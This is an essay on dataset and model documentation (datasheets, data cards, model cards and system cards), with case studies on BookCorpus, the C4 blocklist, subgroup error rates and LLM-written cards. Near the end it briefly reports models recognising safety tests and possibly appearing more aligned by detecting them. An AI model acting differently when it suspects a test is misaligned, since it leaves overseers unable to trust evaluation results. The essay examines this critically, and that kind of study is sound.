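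The analogy with component datasheets is weaker for testing. Component makers follow international standards that specify the tests, whereas dataset creators mostly describe their own work in their own words. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. A datasheet also does not establish construct validity, the degree to which data measure what their creators say they measure, although it may give readers enough information to see that it is lacking.

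### What the questions bring out

The questions follow the life of a dataset. The version that Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, gave to practitioners has 51 of them in seven groups:

| Group | Questions | What the creators describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | 3 | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it |
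| Composition | 16 | What the items are, how many there are, and which are missing, repeated or sensitive |
| Collection | 11 | How, when and from whom they got the data, and whether those people agreed |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the original |
| Uses | 5 | What people have done with the data and what they should avoid doing |
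| Distribution | 6 | Who can get the data and on what terms |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who looks after the dataset and how they correct errors |

Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining the questions with researchers, product teams and lawyers. They found that teams tended to skip a section on legal and ethical considerations, so they spread its contents across the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that dataset creators would not have to make legal judgements.

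One stated aim of a datasheet is to make a dataset's creators reflect on their "underlying assumptions", but none of its questions contains the word. Asking for facts makes sense because they are easier to supply and easier for critics to check. But a creator can often answer truthfully and in full while leaving readers to work out the assumption. How much they have to work out varies a lot between questions.

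One of the best questions in a datasheet is "Is the sample representative of the larger set?" Creators who answer "yes" have stated an assumption, and they are then asked how they tested it. But the creators also decide what the larger set is. A team that randomly picks a tenth of the posts on a web forum can truthfully answer that its sample represents the forum, without revealing its assumption that people on the forum write like the people who will use the model.

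Another question is "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?", where "target" means the outcome a model learns to predict. The makers of the health-care software could have answered truthfully that the label was medical costs. Readers would then have learned that the software predicted costs, but not that this choice relied on the premise that cost reflects need equally well in Black and White patients.

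The creators also have to describe who collected the data and how much those people were paid. If they answer that they paid students 15 dollars an hour, readers learn that the creators considered students suitable, but not why. The missing reason hardly matters if the students marked which photographs contain a cat. But if they marked which jokes are offensive, anyone who uses the labels to moderate a website relies on the assumption that students take offence at the same things as everybody else.

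### BookCorpus

In a paper presented in 2015, researchers in Toronto and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced BookCorpus, a collection of books from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books. They wanted to match dialogue in films with the corresponding passages in books. Other developers then used the collection to help train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and early models in OpenAI's GPT series. The only information they had about it was a short description and six summary statistics, such as the number of words.

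Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet about six years later. The creators no longer offered the collection to the public by then, and Bandy and Vincent got it through a security flaw on the creators' website, which they reported. Their copy may differ from the one other developers used. The files of separate sentences matched the published word count exactly, but the files of whole books were more than 170 million words short.

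According to the published description, the collection contained 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent compared file names, checked the matches with a program that finds differences between files, and found only 7,185 different books, so about a third of the files were extra copies. Anyone with the collection could have found this out in an afternoon. Of the 7,185 books, 2,930 occurred more than once and six occurred five times. Copies of the same book were in different genre folders, so the creators had apparently counted some books once per genre.

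Romance made up 26.1 per cent of the BookCorpus files, compared with 16.0 per cent of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. For historical fiction the figures were 1.6 and 4.5 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the BookCorpus figures include duplicate copies and the website had changed since 2015. The creators took only free books of at least 20,000 words, but this rule probably explains only a small part of the gap in romance, since a replica that another developer made in 2020 by the same method has 18.0 per cent romance.

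Copyright was a more serious problem. A sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to buy a copy occurred 788 times, and one forbidding redistribution of the book, even for non-commercial purposes, occurred 111 times. The creators seem to have assumed that anyone may copy and redistribute a book that is free to download. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing the collection violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books, although they leave the details to copyright experts. They also matched 2,680 of the books with current listings and found that 406 now cost money, so people could still get books for free from the collection after the writers had decided to sell them.

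How much each false assumption matters depends on what the dataset is used for. Bandy and Vincent concede that the extra copies may not have harmed the original project on films. Someone training a general-purpose language model has more reason to worry about repeated text and about the model learning so much English from romance novels. Bandy and Vincent did not train a model on a corrected copy, so the size of the effect on models such as BERT is unclear. The false copyright assumption mattered from the start, because it affects whether the collection should be distributed at all.

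The case is decent evidence that the questions are worth asking, but it also shows that the results depend on who answers them. The standard list includes a question about errors and redundancies. In 2015, creators in a hurry could have truthfully answered "none known" without checking. Bandy and Vincent found the problems because they looked for them. Some of their findings came from their own questions, including one that led them to compare the dataset's genres with those on the rest of the website.

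### Whose text a blocklist removed

Two people can check 11,038 files, but later collections of training text are far too large to check by hand, so developers clean them with automatic rules. Colin Raffel and colleagues built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used it to train a language model called T5. To keep out offensive material, they discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

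This list's original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. A false alarm there does almost no harm, since the user can finish typing the word, but when the list is used to filter training data, a false alarm removes a whole page.

Raffel and colleagues published the rule and the code but left two premises implicit: that a model should not learn from a page containing a listed word, and that the pages removed by mistake do not come mainly from particular groups. A datasheet might not have revealed them, because naming the list would have fully answered the question about preprocessing.

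*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested both premises by rebuilding the corpus without the blocklist and comparing the two versions. The blocklist had reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to 156 billion. It removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

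Dodge and colleagues had a program sort 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist therefore caught much of what its users wanted to catch, but also removed many harmless pages.

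They then estimated which variety of English each page resembled most:

| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of the finished corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These estimates rest on assumptions too. Dodge and colleagues did not know who wrote the pages, so they relied on a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. Web pages are not much like tweets. The model may also treat some of the listed words as signs of African American English, which would exaggerate the gap. But that overlap is partly what makes the list a problem. It includes a slur that, as Dodge and colleagues note, people consider less offensive when a Black speaker uses it, and a rule based only on words treats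 both uses the same.

The blocklist explains little of why C4 has so few pages in African American English. If it removed 42 per cent of these pages and the rest make up 0.07 per cent of C4, they would have made up only about 0.11 per cent without it. Dropping the blocklist would help somewhat, but the choice of source and the other filters had already left very few such pages.

The assumption that C4's filters kept natural English was also doubtful. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website, and it uses software to translate foreign patents. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require applications in another language, so much of their English text was probably machine-translated.

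Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers document what they exclude as well as what they include, and that they stop using blocklists. The first recommendation has stronger support. The comparison required both versions of the corpus, and few outsiders would recreate them, because running the published code costs thousands of dollars. The argument against blocklists depends on what replaces them, because dropping the list without a replacement would let the sexual material back in.

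*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first filter that checks only web addresses. It combines a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for words in the address, in which worse words count more. A medical page with one rude word in its text can pass this filter, but the developers assume that an address indicates what is on the page.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) also describes blocking whole websites. A footnote explains that the developers would rather lose harmless sites than keep harmful ones, so the blocklist includes many harmless websites. Rudner thought scientists cannot avoid value judgements of this kind, and the paper deserves credit for stating this one. Readers still need to know whose harmless websites the blocklist removed, which Dodge and colleagues measured for C4.

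### Asking about assumptions more directly

Several researchers have designed forms that go further than datasheets. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data. According to Heger and colleagues, a dataset's creators use them to describe the speakers and the variety of language, so that readers can judge how far results will generalise. A data statement for C4 would have drawn attention to the near absence of African American English. But as Dodge and colleagues point out, people who scrape the web usually don't know who wrote the pages, so the most useful answers are often unavailable for the largest datasets.

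Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, describe a form they developed at Google while helping 12 teams write 22 cards. They divide each topic into questions at three depths, with the deepest questions about decisions and assumptions. On sensitive personal attributes, for example, a team first ticks which ones the dataset contains. It then explains whether it collected them on purpose or someone could infer them from other data. Finally, it explains why it included them and how this might affect the use of the dataset.

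Teams found the tick-box questions easiest, but the answers to them were of little use. The deepest questions gave teams the most trouble, because they had to put into words what they knew only implicitly, but the answers were the ones that helped people assess risks and improve the data. This roughly fits Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, and it suggests that forms will end up with mostly shallow questions unless somebody insists on the deeper ones.

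Pushkarna and colleagues also saw teams fill in cards without thinking through the answers. Some copied a finished card for a similar dataset and left in answers that were wrong for their own, so errors spread from card to card. Others wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, so readers couldn't tell whether a question didn't apply or the team didn't know the answer.

In two cases, though, writing the card raised useful questions. One team had labelled people in photographs with their apparent age range, and reviewers noticed in the card that nearly 40 per cent of the labels were "unknown". The team found this was fairly typical for such data and attributed it to the small size of the images of people, since 30 per cent of the marked areas covered less than 1 per cent of the picture. Another team spent about 20 hours on a card for a set of biographies meant for testing translation. Writing it led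 them to consider their assumptions and rethink parts of the design, including how to define gender. This delayed the project but, in the view of Pushkarna and colleagues, produced a better dataset. Pushkarna and colleagues designed the form themselves, and they call their evidence anecdotal.

The most direct question is in *CrowdWorkSheets*, the framework behind the one-word PaLM 2 answer about annotators. It reads, "What assumptions do you make about annotators?" The framework's authors illustrate it with an imaginary team that wants to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team lists three assumptions:

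- Annotators who say they know English and social media have enough context to interpret the tweets.
- Annotators will draw on their own experience if the team explains that it expects them to disagree.
- Annotators will take more time over difficult tweets if the team pays them well.

This is much more informative than a typical datasheet answer because a critic can see at once how to test each item. For example, the team could pay two groups different rates and compare how long they take.

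Even so, the imaginary team relies on further assumptions elsewhere in the form. In explaining its instructions, it mentions that some annotators will rush, and assumes that their careless answers are randomly distributed. If people in a hurry mostly click "not toxic", the finished dataset will understate toxicity. The team also rejects annotators who do not label as toxic certain tweets that all its members considered unambiguously toxic. This assumes that anyone who disagrees holds harmful views, when some may know the slang better. The paper's example answers are explicitly not meant to be complete, but if experts leave important assumptions out of the box meant for them, busy engineers will probably leave out more.

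### How people read and write datasheets

There is some evidence that a datasheet helps its readers. In 2021, Karen Boyd gave data scientists and machine-learning engineers a dataset and a hypothetical task, and had them think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. According to Heger and colleagues' summary, these participants mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The design is sensible because both groups worked on the same problem. However, the datasheet was written by Boyd, who cared about its quality. Participants also only had to mention problems, whereas in a real project they might notice the same problem and use the data anyway because of a deadline.

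To study the people who fill in datasheets, Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. They interviewed each practitioner before and after asking them to answer all 51 questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. This gave the researchers 11 datasheets to analyse.

Many of the answers were very short. When asked what a dataset was for and what gap it was meant to fill, one data scientist wrote only that it was for training a particular model. Five participants answered "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" with some version of "no". They probably had no such task in mind and wanted to move on, but taken literally, their answer means that the data are suitable for everything, an assumption none of them could have justified.

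The participants mostly wrote for themselves and their colleagues, and left terms undefined that an outsider would not know. Several thought the code was the best documentation because it "still remains the source of truth". Code records exactly what a team did to its data, but usually not why. A critic reading the C4 code, for example, would have found the blocklist but not the reasons for trusting it.

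Hardly any participants connected the datasheet questions with fairness or harm until an interviewer raised the subject, although those concerns were among the main reasons for inventing datasheets. One participant objected to speculating about how a dataset might affect people and thought documenting its approved uses would be better. Explaining why datasheets were a low priority, the same participant said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

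The participants did see benefits. One team had trained a model on data of unknown origin and found the data useless as a result, so it had begun writing its own simple datasheets. Others thought documentation would preserve knowledge when people left, and several said the questions had made them think.

Heger and colleagues warn against treating this as an evaluation of datasheets, and the setting differs from what Gebru and colleagues recommend. The participants received every question at once in a 15-page document after their datasets existed, too late for the questions to influence the design. Ten chose data that arrive in a continuous stream, although datasheets were designed for fixed datasets, and only two were making a dataset for people outside the company. Better timing and a shorter list might well produce better answers. The lack of any reward for writing them is harder to fix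 and probably common.

Together, the studies suggest that good datasheets are useful but that ordinary working conditions tend to produce poor ones. Boyd's result may therefore not hold at a company that tells every team to fill in a datasheet. Researchers could test this by giving readers the datasheets that busy teams actually write and checking whether those readers notice more problems than readers without a datasheet.

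### Records for computers

Nearly everyone Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to do more of the work of documenting datasets. Gebru and colleagues had ruled this out because the main purpose of a datasheet is to make the dataset's creators think. Both are partly right, since a program can count the items in a dataset more reliably than a person but can't explain why the creators thought those items were suitable.

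Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It builds on a vocabulary that search engines already use for web pages, and records a dataset's name, licence, files and internal structure in standard fields (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, *Croissant*, 2024). By 2024, three large repositories had adopted it, covering more than 400,000 datasets. People can search across all of them, and machine-learning software can load the data directly. No collection of written datasheets offers anything similar. Dataset creators also have a reason to fill in the fields, because doing so makes their datasets easier to find and use.

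An extension to Croissant covers subjects closer to those of a datasheet. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) list 20 extra fields for subjects such as biases, limitations and the demographics of annotators. They hope these will also help companies meet legal duties to describe their data. None of the fields is named for assumptions, and 19 of the 20 accept any text. Software can therefore check whether a dataset's creator has written something about biases, which is useful for finding gaps, but not whether the entry is any good.

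Akhtar and colleagues tested the format by having nine volunteers describe ten well-known datasets from the published documentation, with three volunteers per dataset. They measured how closely the wording of the descriptions matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.55 for basic fields such as the licence and 0.41 for fields from the extension. For annotator demographics it was 0.29, with a median of 0.05. Some of the mismatch is unimportant, because two people can describe the same fact in different words. But the volunteers also reported that some information was missing or hard to extract. All nine came from the community that develops Croissant, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

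One of Jain and colleagues' examples appears to contain a mistake. It describes ROOTS, a huge multilingual collection of text that researchers used to train a language model called BLOOM. The entry under "biases" is about safety ratings for conversations, which ROOTS doesn't have. The text fits another of their examples, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Software that checks the format would accept the entry because the field contains text. Only a reader who knows something about ROOTS would see that the entry belongs to a different dataset.

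## Model cards and system cards

A developer choosing a trained model needs to know what it is for and how often it goes wrong, but a datasheet for the training data covers neither. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document, the model card, which reports a model's intended uses, test results and limits in one or two pages.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections. The first three cover basic details of the model, its intended use, and the factors that might affect how well it works, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph. The next three describe the metrics, evaluation data and training data. The last three give the test results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

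Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to disclose "what assumptions were made during its development", but they didn't include a section titled "Assumptions". Instead, they ask developers to explain particular choices, including the performance measures, the test data and the decision threshold (the score at which the model's output counts as a "yes"). Choosing the threshold involves a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, the people running a surveillance system may want it to miss as few faces as possible, while the people under surveillance may care more about false matches. They recommend that developers publish both error rates and explain which one they tried harder to reduce.

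### What an average hides

The most distinctive feature of a model card is its separate results for different groups of people and for intersections of groups, such as older women. Anyone who applies an overall error rate to one group is assuming that the model works equally well for everyone. But the overall rate is an average weighted by each group's share of the test set, so it can look good even if the model works badly for a small group.

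Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its developers trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and reported four error rates:

| Error rate | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| False positive rate | Of the people who are not smiling, the share the model labels as smiling |
| False negative rate | Of the people who are smiling, the share the model labels as not smiling |
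| False discovery rate | Of the people the model labels as smiling, the share who are not |
| False omission rate | Of the people the model labels as not smiling, the share who are |

Overall, all four error rates were between 4 and 14 per cent. But the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and men in general had a higher false negative rate.

For example, suppose the model labels 1,000 people as smiling, 100 of them older men. If 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the false discovery rate is 10 per cent. But if 30 of those mistakes are about older men, the rate is 30 per cent for them and about 8 per cent for everyone else. A developer who saw only the overall figure could reasonably use the model in an app for sorting family photographs, where it would keep labelling older men as smiling when they weren't.

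Looking at age and gender separately may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues mention a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were White women and the factory workers were Black men, so the company could have hired many people from both groups and still discriminated against Black women.

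The model might have a high false discovery rate for older men because they smile less in photographs, even if it reads their faces as well as anyone else's. Suppose its false positive and false negative rates are 10 per cent for every group. If 500 people in a group of 1,000 are smiling, the model labels 450 of them and 50 of the others as smiling, so the false discovery rate is 10 per cent. If only 200 are smiling, it labels 180 of them and 80 of the others as smiling, and the rate rises to 31 per cent. Publishing the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates for each group lets readers check whether this explains the difference.

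Developers also have to decide which groups to compare. The smile card lists factors that are probably relevant, including race, skin type, camera and lighting, separately from those the developers evaluated. They evaluated only gender and age, because CelebA had labels for these. The separation is useful because any factor listed only as relevant marks an untested assumption that the model works equally well across it.

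Testing every combination of gender, age and skin type would require far more data. Two genders, two age groups and the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale make 24 groups. If 1,200 photographs were divided evenly, each group would have 50. A measured error rate of 10 per cent would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 per cent for a single group, compared with about 8 to 12 per cent for the whole set. Developers therefore have to guess in advance which differences matter most.

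The smile card's other disclosures vary in quality. The developers warn against using the model to detect emotions because annotators judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling. They say CelebA was "chosen as a basic proof-of-concept", which is honest but gives no reason to think that celebrities' photographs resemble anyone else's. The ethical considerations section mentions that the faces belong to celebrities, seemingly as a point about privacy, but the card doesn't list this as a limit on the results.

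A second example is the card for a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The developers tested the model by inserting words such as "lesbian" and "gay" into toxic and harmless template sentences. The first version did badly on several of these words, and the fifth did better. The developers explain that they used templates because real comments about frequently attacked groups are disproportionately toxic, and they admit that the templates cover only a small set of comments. They therefore declared and justified their assumption that template sentences can stand in for real comments, although testing it would require a comparison with real ones. Some users had already noticed the first version's problem, so the card confirmed a known bias, but a team that ran the same test before release could have found it earlier.

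### What users can do with published error rates

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. The card shows how useful group results are in practice. Online platforms detect known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material, and they use classifiers to find new ones. The card covers training data, demographic performance, known limitations and how OpenAI selected the classifier (OpenAI, 2026). In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) consider this a rare step in a field where developers disclose very little. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, was the lead author of the original model card proposal, so they are not neutral about model cards.

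Without a model card, a platform may not know how a classifier for child abuse images works. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some developers train on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combined method assumes that abuse images show visible nudity and a person who looks like a child, so it can miss images where the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. Engineers choosing a tool typically can't find out which method a supplier uses.

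OpenAI's card also gives detection rates by race. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main signal flagged about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. An average could easily have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the abuse images in the test set were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88 per cent of the rest, the overall detection rate would still be about 85 per cent.

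A platform that knows these figures can lower the threshold so that the classifier catches more abuse, though this also sends more false alarms to human reviewers. It can also add a second tool, or send borderline images to reviewers instead of ignoring them. It can't easily lower the threshold only for images of Black children, because it would first need another model to estimate the race of the people in each image, and that model would also make mistakes.

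The number of false alarms limits how far a platform can lower the threshold. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Reviewers could use some of the time saved to check the extra images that a lower threshold would flag.

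Results from OpenAI's early partners are harder to use because the partners measured different things. Reviewers at one company, fal, confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. The first figure is the share of flags that were right and the second is the share of cases the classifier caught, so they don't show whether it works better on drawings.

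The racial comparison also relies on assumptions. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the gap matters for real children only if the test set is realistic, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. The figures also don't explain why the gap exists. But OpenAI tested the assumption that its classifier protects all children equally well, found it false and published the result, which its customers and critics can act on.

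Other suppliers don't publish cards, so nobody outside can tell whether their classifiers have a smaller or larger gap. A customer who sees OpenAI's 61.3 per cent and switches to a supplier without a published figure is assuming, without evidence, that the other classifier does better. Disclosing first is therefore risky. Rodriguez and colleagues say that companies fear criticism and even legal liability, and they argue that hiding the gaps doesn't remove them.

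### Asking developers for their reasons

A card describes a finished model, so its readers learn about a design choice mostly through its results. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, propose eight questions that developers answer while designing a model, giving a reason for each choice. They illustrate the questions with a fictional project, loosely based on a well-known image classifier called AlexNet, to sort social media pictures by the objects in them. Four of the questions, slightly paraphrased, show how this works:

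| Question | The developers' choice | What they expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are good examples of the behaviour we want? | ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures from websites, plus mirrored, shifted and recoloured copies | The pictures resemble those users will have, and the changes don't affect which object a picture shows |
| Which features of the examples are relevant? | Grids of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours | Keeping pixels in their places helps the model detect objects |
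| What kinds of patterns should the model use? | A network whose first layers look for patterns in neighbouring pixels | Neighbouring pixels reveal shapes and textures, which identify objects |
| How do we compare competing models? | By their predictions on the training pictures, with a penalty that discourages over-complex models | The penalty keeps the model from fitting quirks of the training pictures |

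The answers are much easier to challenge than a typical entry in a card. A critic could compare ImageNet with a sample of social media pictures, or point out that mirroring is harmless for a picture of a dog but not for an arrow that points left. Enni and Assent compare the record to preregistration, in which scientists write down an experiment's design before running it. Developers state what they expect before they see the results, so they can't adjust their reasons to fit the results. If the model later misbehaves, they can also check whether the design was wrong or they implemented it badly.

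The question about patterns is worth asking because researchers can be wrong about which patterns a network uses. For example, researchers had assumed that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by building up increasingly complex shapes, but experiments designed to check this found that the networks relied heavily on texture. Their accuracy on ImageNet had not revealed the mistake because texture is often enough to identify an object in that dataset.

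The questions would probably have helped with the health-cost software too. Its developers would have had to write that the model was meant to find patients who needed extra care, and that they compared candidate models by how well they predicted costs. A reader who saw both answers on one page would naturally ask what connects them. The model card covers intended use and performance measures, but it doesn't prompt developers to explain why the model's prediction target is a good stand-in for the goal.

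The main weakness is that Enni and Assent invented both the project and the reasons, so their example shows careful answers but not what a busy team would write. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study often answered datasheet questions in a few words, and questions about reasons are harder to answer. Enni and Assent see their method as complementary to model cards, and a developer could attach the answers to a card.

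### What cards contain in practice

Most evidence about real cards comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, where the card forms much of a model's web page. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards there in 2024. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that quality varied greatly and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Readers would expect to find assumptions that somebody had tested or begun to doubt in those sections.

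Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Of these, 67 per cent had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. The mean was about 436 words because a few cards were very long, and the shortest had 11 characters. A 238-word card has room to explain what the model does and how to run it, but little room for results by group or the reasons behind a threshold.

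Many of these models are adaptations of other models. A developer trains an existing model further on new data and publishes the result, which others may adapt again. Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to get shorter along these chains and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Readers can rely on the original model's card to fill the gaps only if they assume that its test results and warnings still apply after further training. This assumption is sometimes false, since Laufer and colleagues also found that models tend to go from supporting many languages to supporting only English.

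Popular models have better documentation, but it is not always extensive. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, looked at 1,000 of the most popular models on the site. Of these, 993 had a card and 926 had one in English, but only 231 of the English cards contained at least 1,000 words of description.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80 per cent. The popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links to papers. This doesn't show that a long card makes a model popular, since large organisations have both well-known models and staff to document them, but it might encourage developers to write more. The sample also excludes more than 97 per cent of the public models on the site, mostly because they were new, small or had fewer than two likes.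 The paper's 31 measures include the number of words, tables and images but not whether a card describes limitations, so a developer could copy every feature it associates with popularity without disclosing any assumptions.

Better cards contain useful material. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) searched ten model cards and ten datasheets for sentences that engineers could turn into requirements for a larger system, including statements of assumptions that a model needs to work properly. It found a significant amount of relevant information, along with repetition and uneven detail. The study deliberately sought good examples by looking for papers that cite the original proposals, so the average card is probably much less useful.

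Researchers have tried to improve cards for both writers and readers. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explores nudging, in which the tools developers already use prompt them to fill in the card as they work. This is a sensible response to a problem Heger and colleagues found with datasheets, which was that participants filled them in only after making the important decisions. For readers, Crisan and colleagues designed interactive cards in 2022, and according to Zhang and colleagues these helped people understand how a model behaves. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested something similar, a slider that shows how error rates change with the threshold. A platform with the child-safety classifier could use such a slider to see how many more images its reviewers would have to check to catch more abuse.

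### Cards written by language models

If developers don't write cards, a language model can. Toma and colleagues gave a language model the papers, settings files and other materials for 48 popular models and had it fill in a card for each, based on Mitchell and colleagues' template. Of the 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section, usually because the cited source didn't support the text or the text was speculative.

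A generated card is better than no card, and probably better than many that people write in a hurry. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers chose popular models with long human-written cards. The model's accompanying paper affected the quality of the generated card most, and settings files barely mattered. Developers who never wrote a card may well not have written a paper either, so the method is likely to work worst for models without cards, which need it most.

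The generated cards were also less similar to the human ones in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. Papers usually report a model's size and training data, so a language model can copy these facts. It can also find the reason for a design choice if the developers wrote it down, but otherwise it can only guess, and the guess may sound convincing. For example, a language model asked to explain why the smile detector's developers chose CelebA might write that the dataset is large and widely used. This would look like a better answer than "basic proof-of-concept", and readers would believe in a justification that the developers never had.

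Zhang and colleagues found signs of this problem on a larger scale. They built a benchmark of 2,541 model and dataset cards by combining papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages, then had language models write cards from the papers alone. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. They measured completeness as the share of fields filled in on the reference card that the generated card also filled in. An invented answer therefore counts as much as a true one, so ranking card-writing systems by this measure alone would reward guessing.

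Agreement between language models doesn't help either. While building the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had three models draft each card and compared the drafts. The drafts were very similar on ethical considerations, but the researchers attribute this mostly to a lack of evidence in the sources. If a paper doesn't discuss ethics, three models can easily fill the gap with similar text or all leave it empty.

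The models in these experiments are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Toma and colleagues used an early-2025 version of Google's Gemini to reorganise existing cards, and Zhang and colleagues tested small versions of GPT-5.1, among others. Newer models would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but they still wouldn't have access to conversations that nobody recorded.

In Ennis's terms, a language model can't recover the assumptions developers used unless they left some trace, but it could still be quite good at suggesting the ones an argument needs. Given the smile card, it could point out that the intended uses require ordinary people's photographs to resemble those of celebrities. Developers should label such suggestions as coming from a language model, and leave the reason blank if nobody remembers it. Similarly, when Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange existing cards,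 they instructed it to write "Not available" for any section the original didn't cover.

### From model cards to system cards

The safety-centred system cards that developers publish with their most capable models are much longer. The smile detector does one thing, so its developers could describe its mistakes with four error rates. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice or help with a cyberattack, and each of these abilities needs its own tests.

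Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 130 times the median card on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's were the longest. At 250 words a minute, a system card of average length takes about two hours to read. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

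The cards vary in content as much as in length. Some focus mostly on benchmark results, while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. Some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. When two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different subsets of the tasks, given the model different tools or let it reason for longer. A reader who compares the two scores assumes that these differences don't matter. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would let people compare models, but people can do this only if developers run similar tests.

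Developers sometimes declare an important assumption in these reports. Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in roughly the same way in tests as in real use. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported models showing signs of recognising a test, and acknowledged that this can reduce confidence in the results. This disclosure is more informative than a general warning that tests are imperfect, because it identifies the assumption and gives evidence against it.

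Readers have to work out the assumptions behind other claims themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning roughly the one that best does what its developers and users intend. To accept this, a reader has to assume that OpenAI tested its earlier models in the same way, that the tests cover the behaviour that matters, and that Astra doesn't just appear more aligned because it is better at detecting tests. A long system card may contain evidence on these points, but readers will have to gather it from many pages unless the developer connects it to the claim.

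Few customers or officials will do that work themselves. Campsie and colleagues point to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of individual system cards are often book-length. People can read his analysis instead of the original report, but they are then trusting him to have noticed which of the developer's assumptions matter.

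## The assumptions between a test score and a claim about a model

A system card may report that a model answered 90 per cent of the questions in a reasoning benchmark correctly. The broader claim that the model is good at reasoning also depends on assumptions about the questions, the scoring and the model. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for that claim. Psychologists developed the idea because they needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

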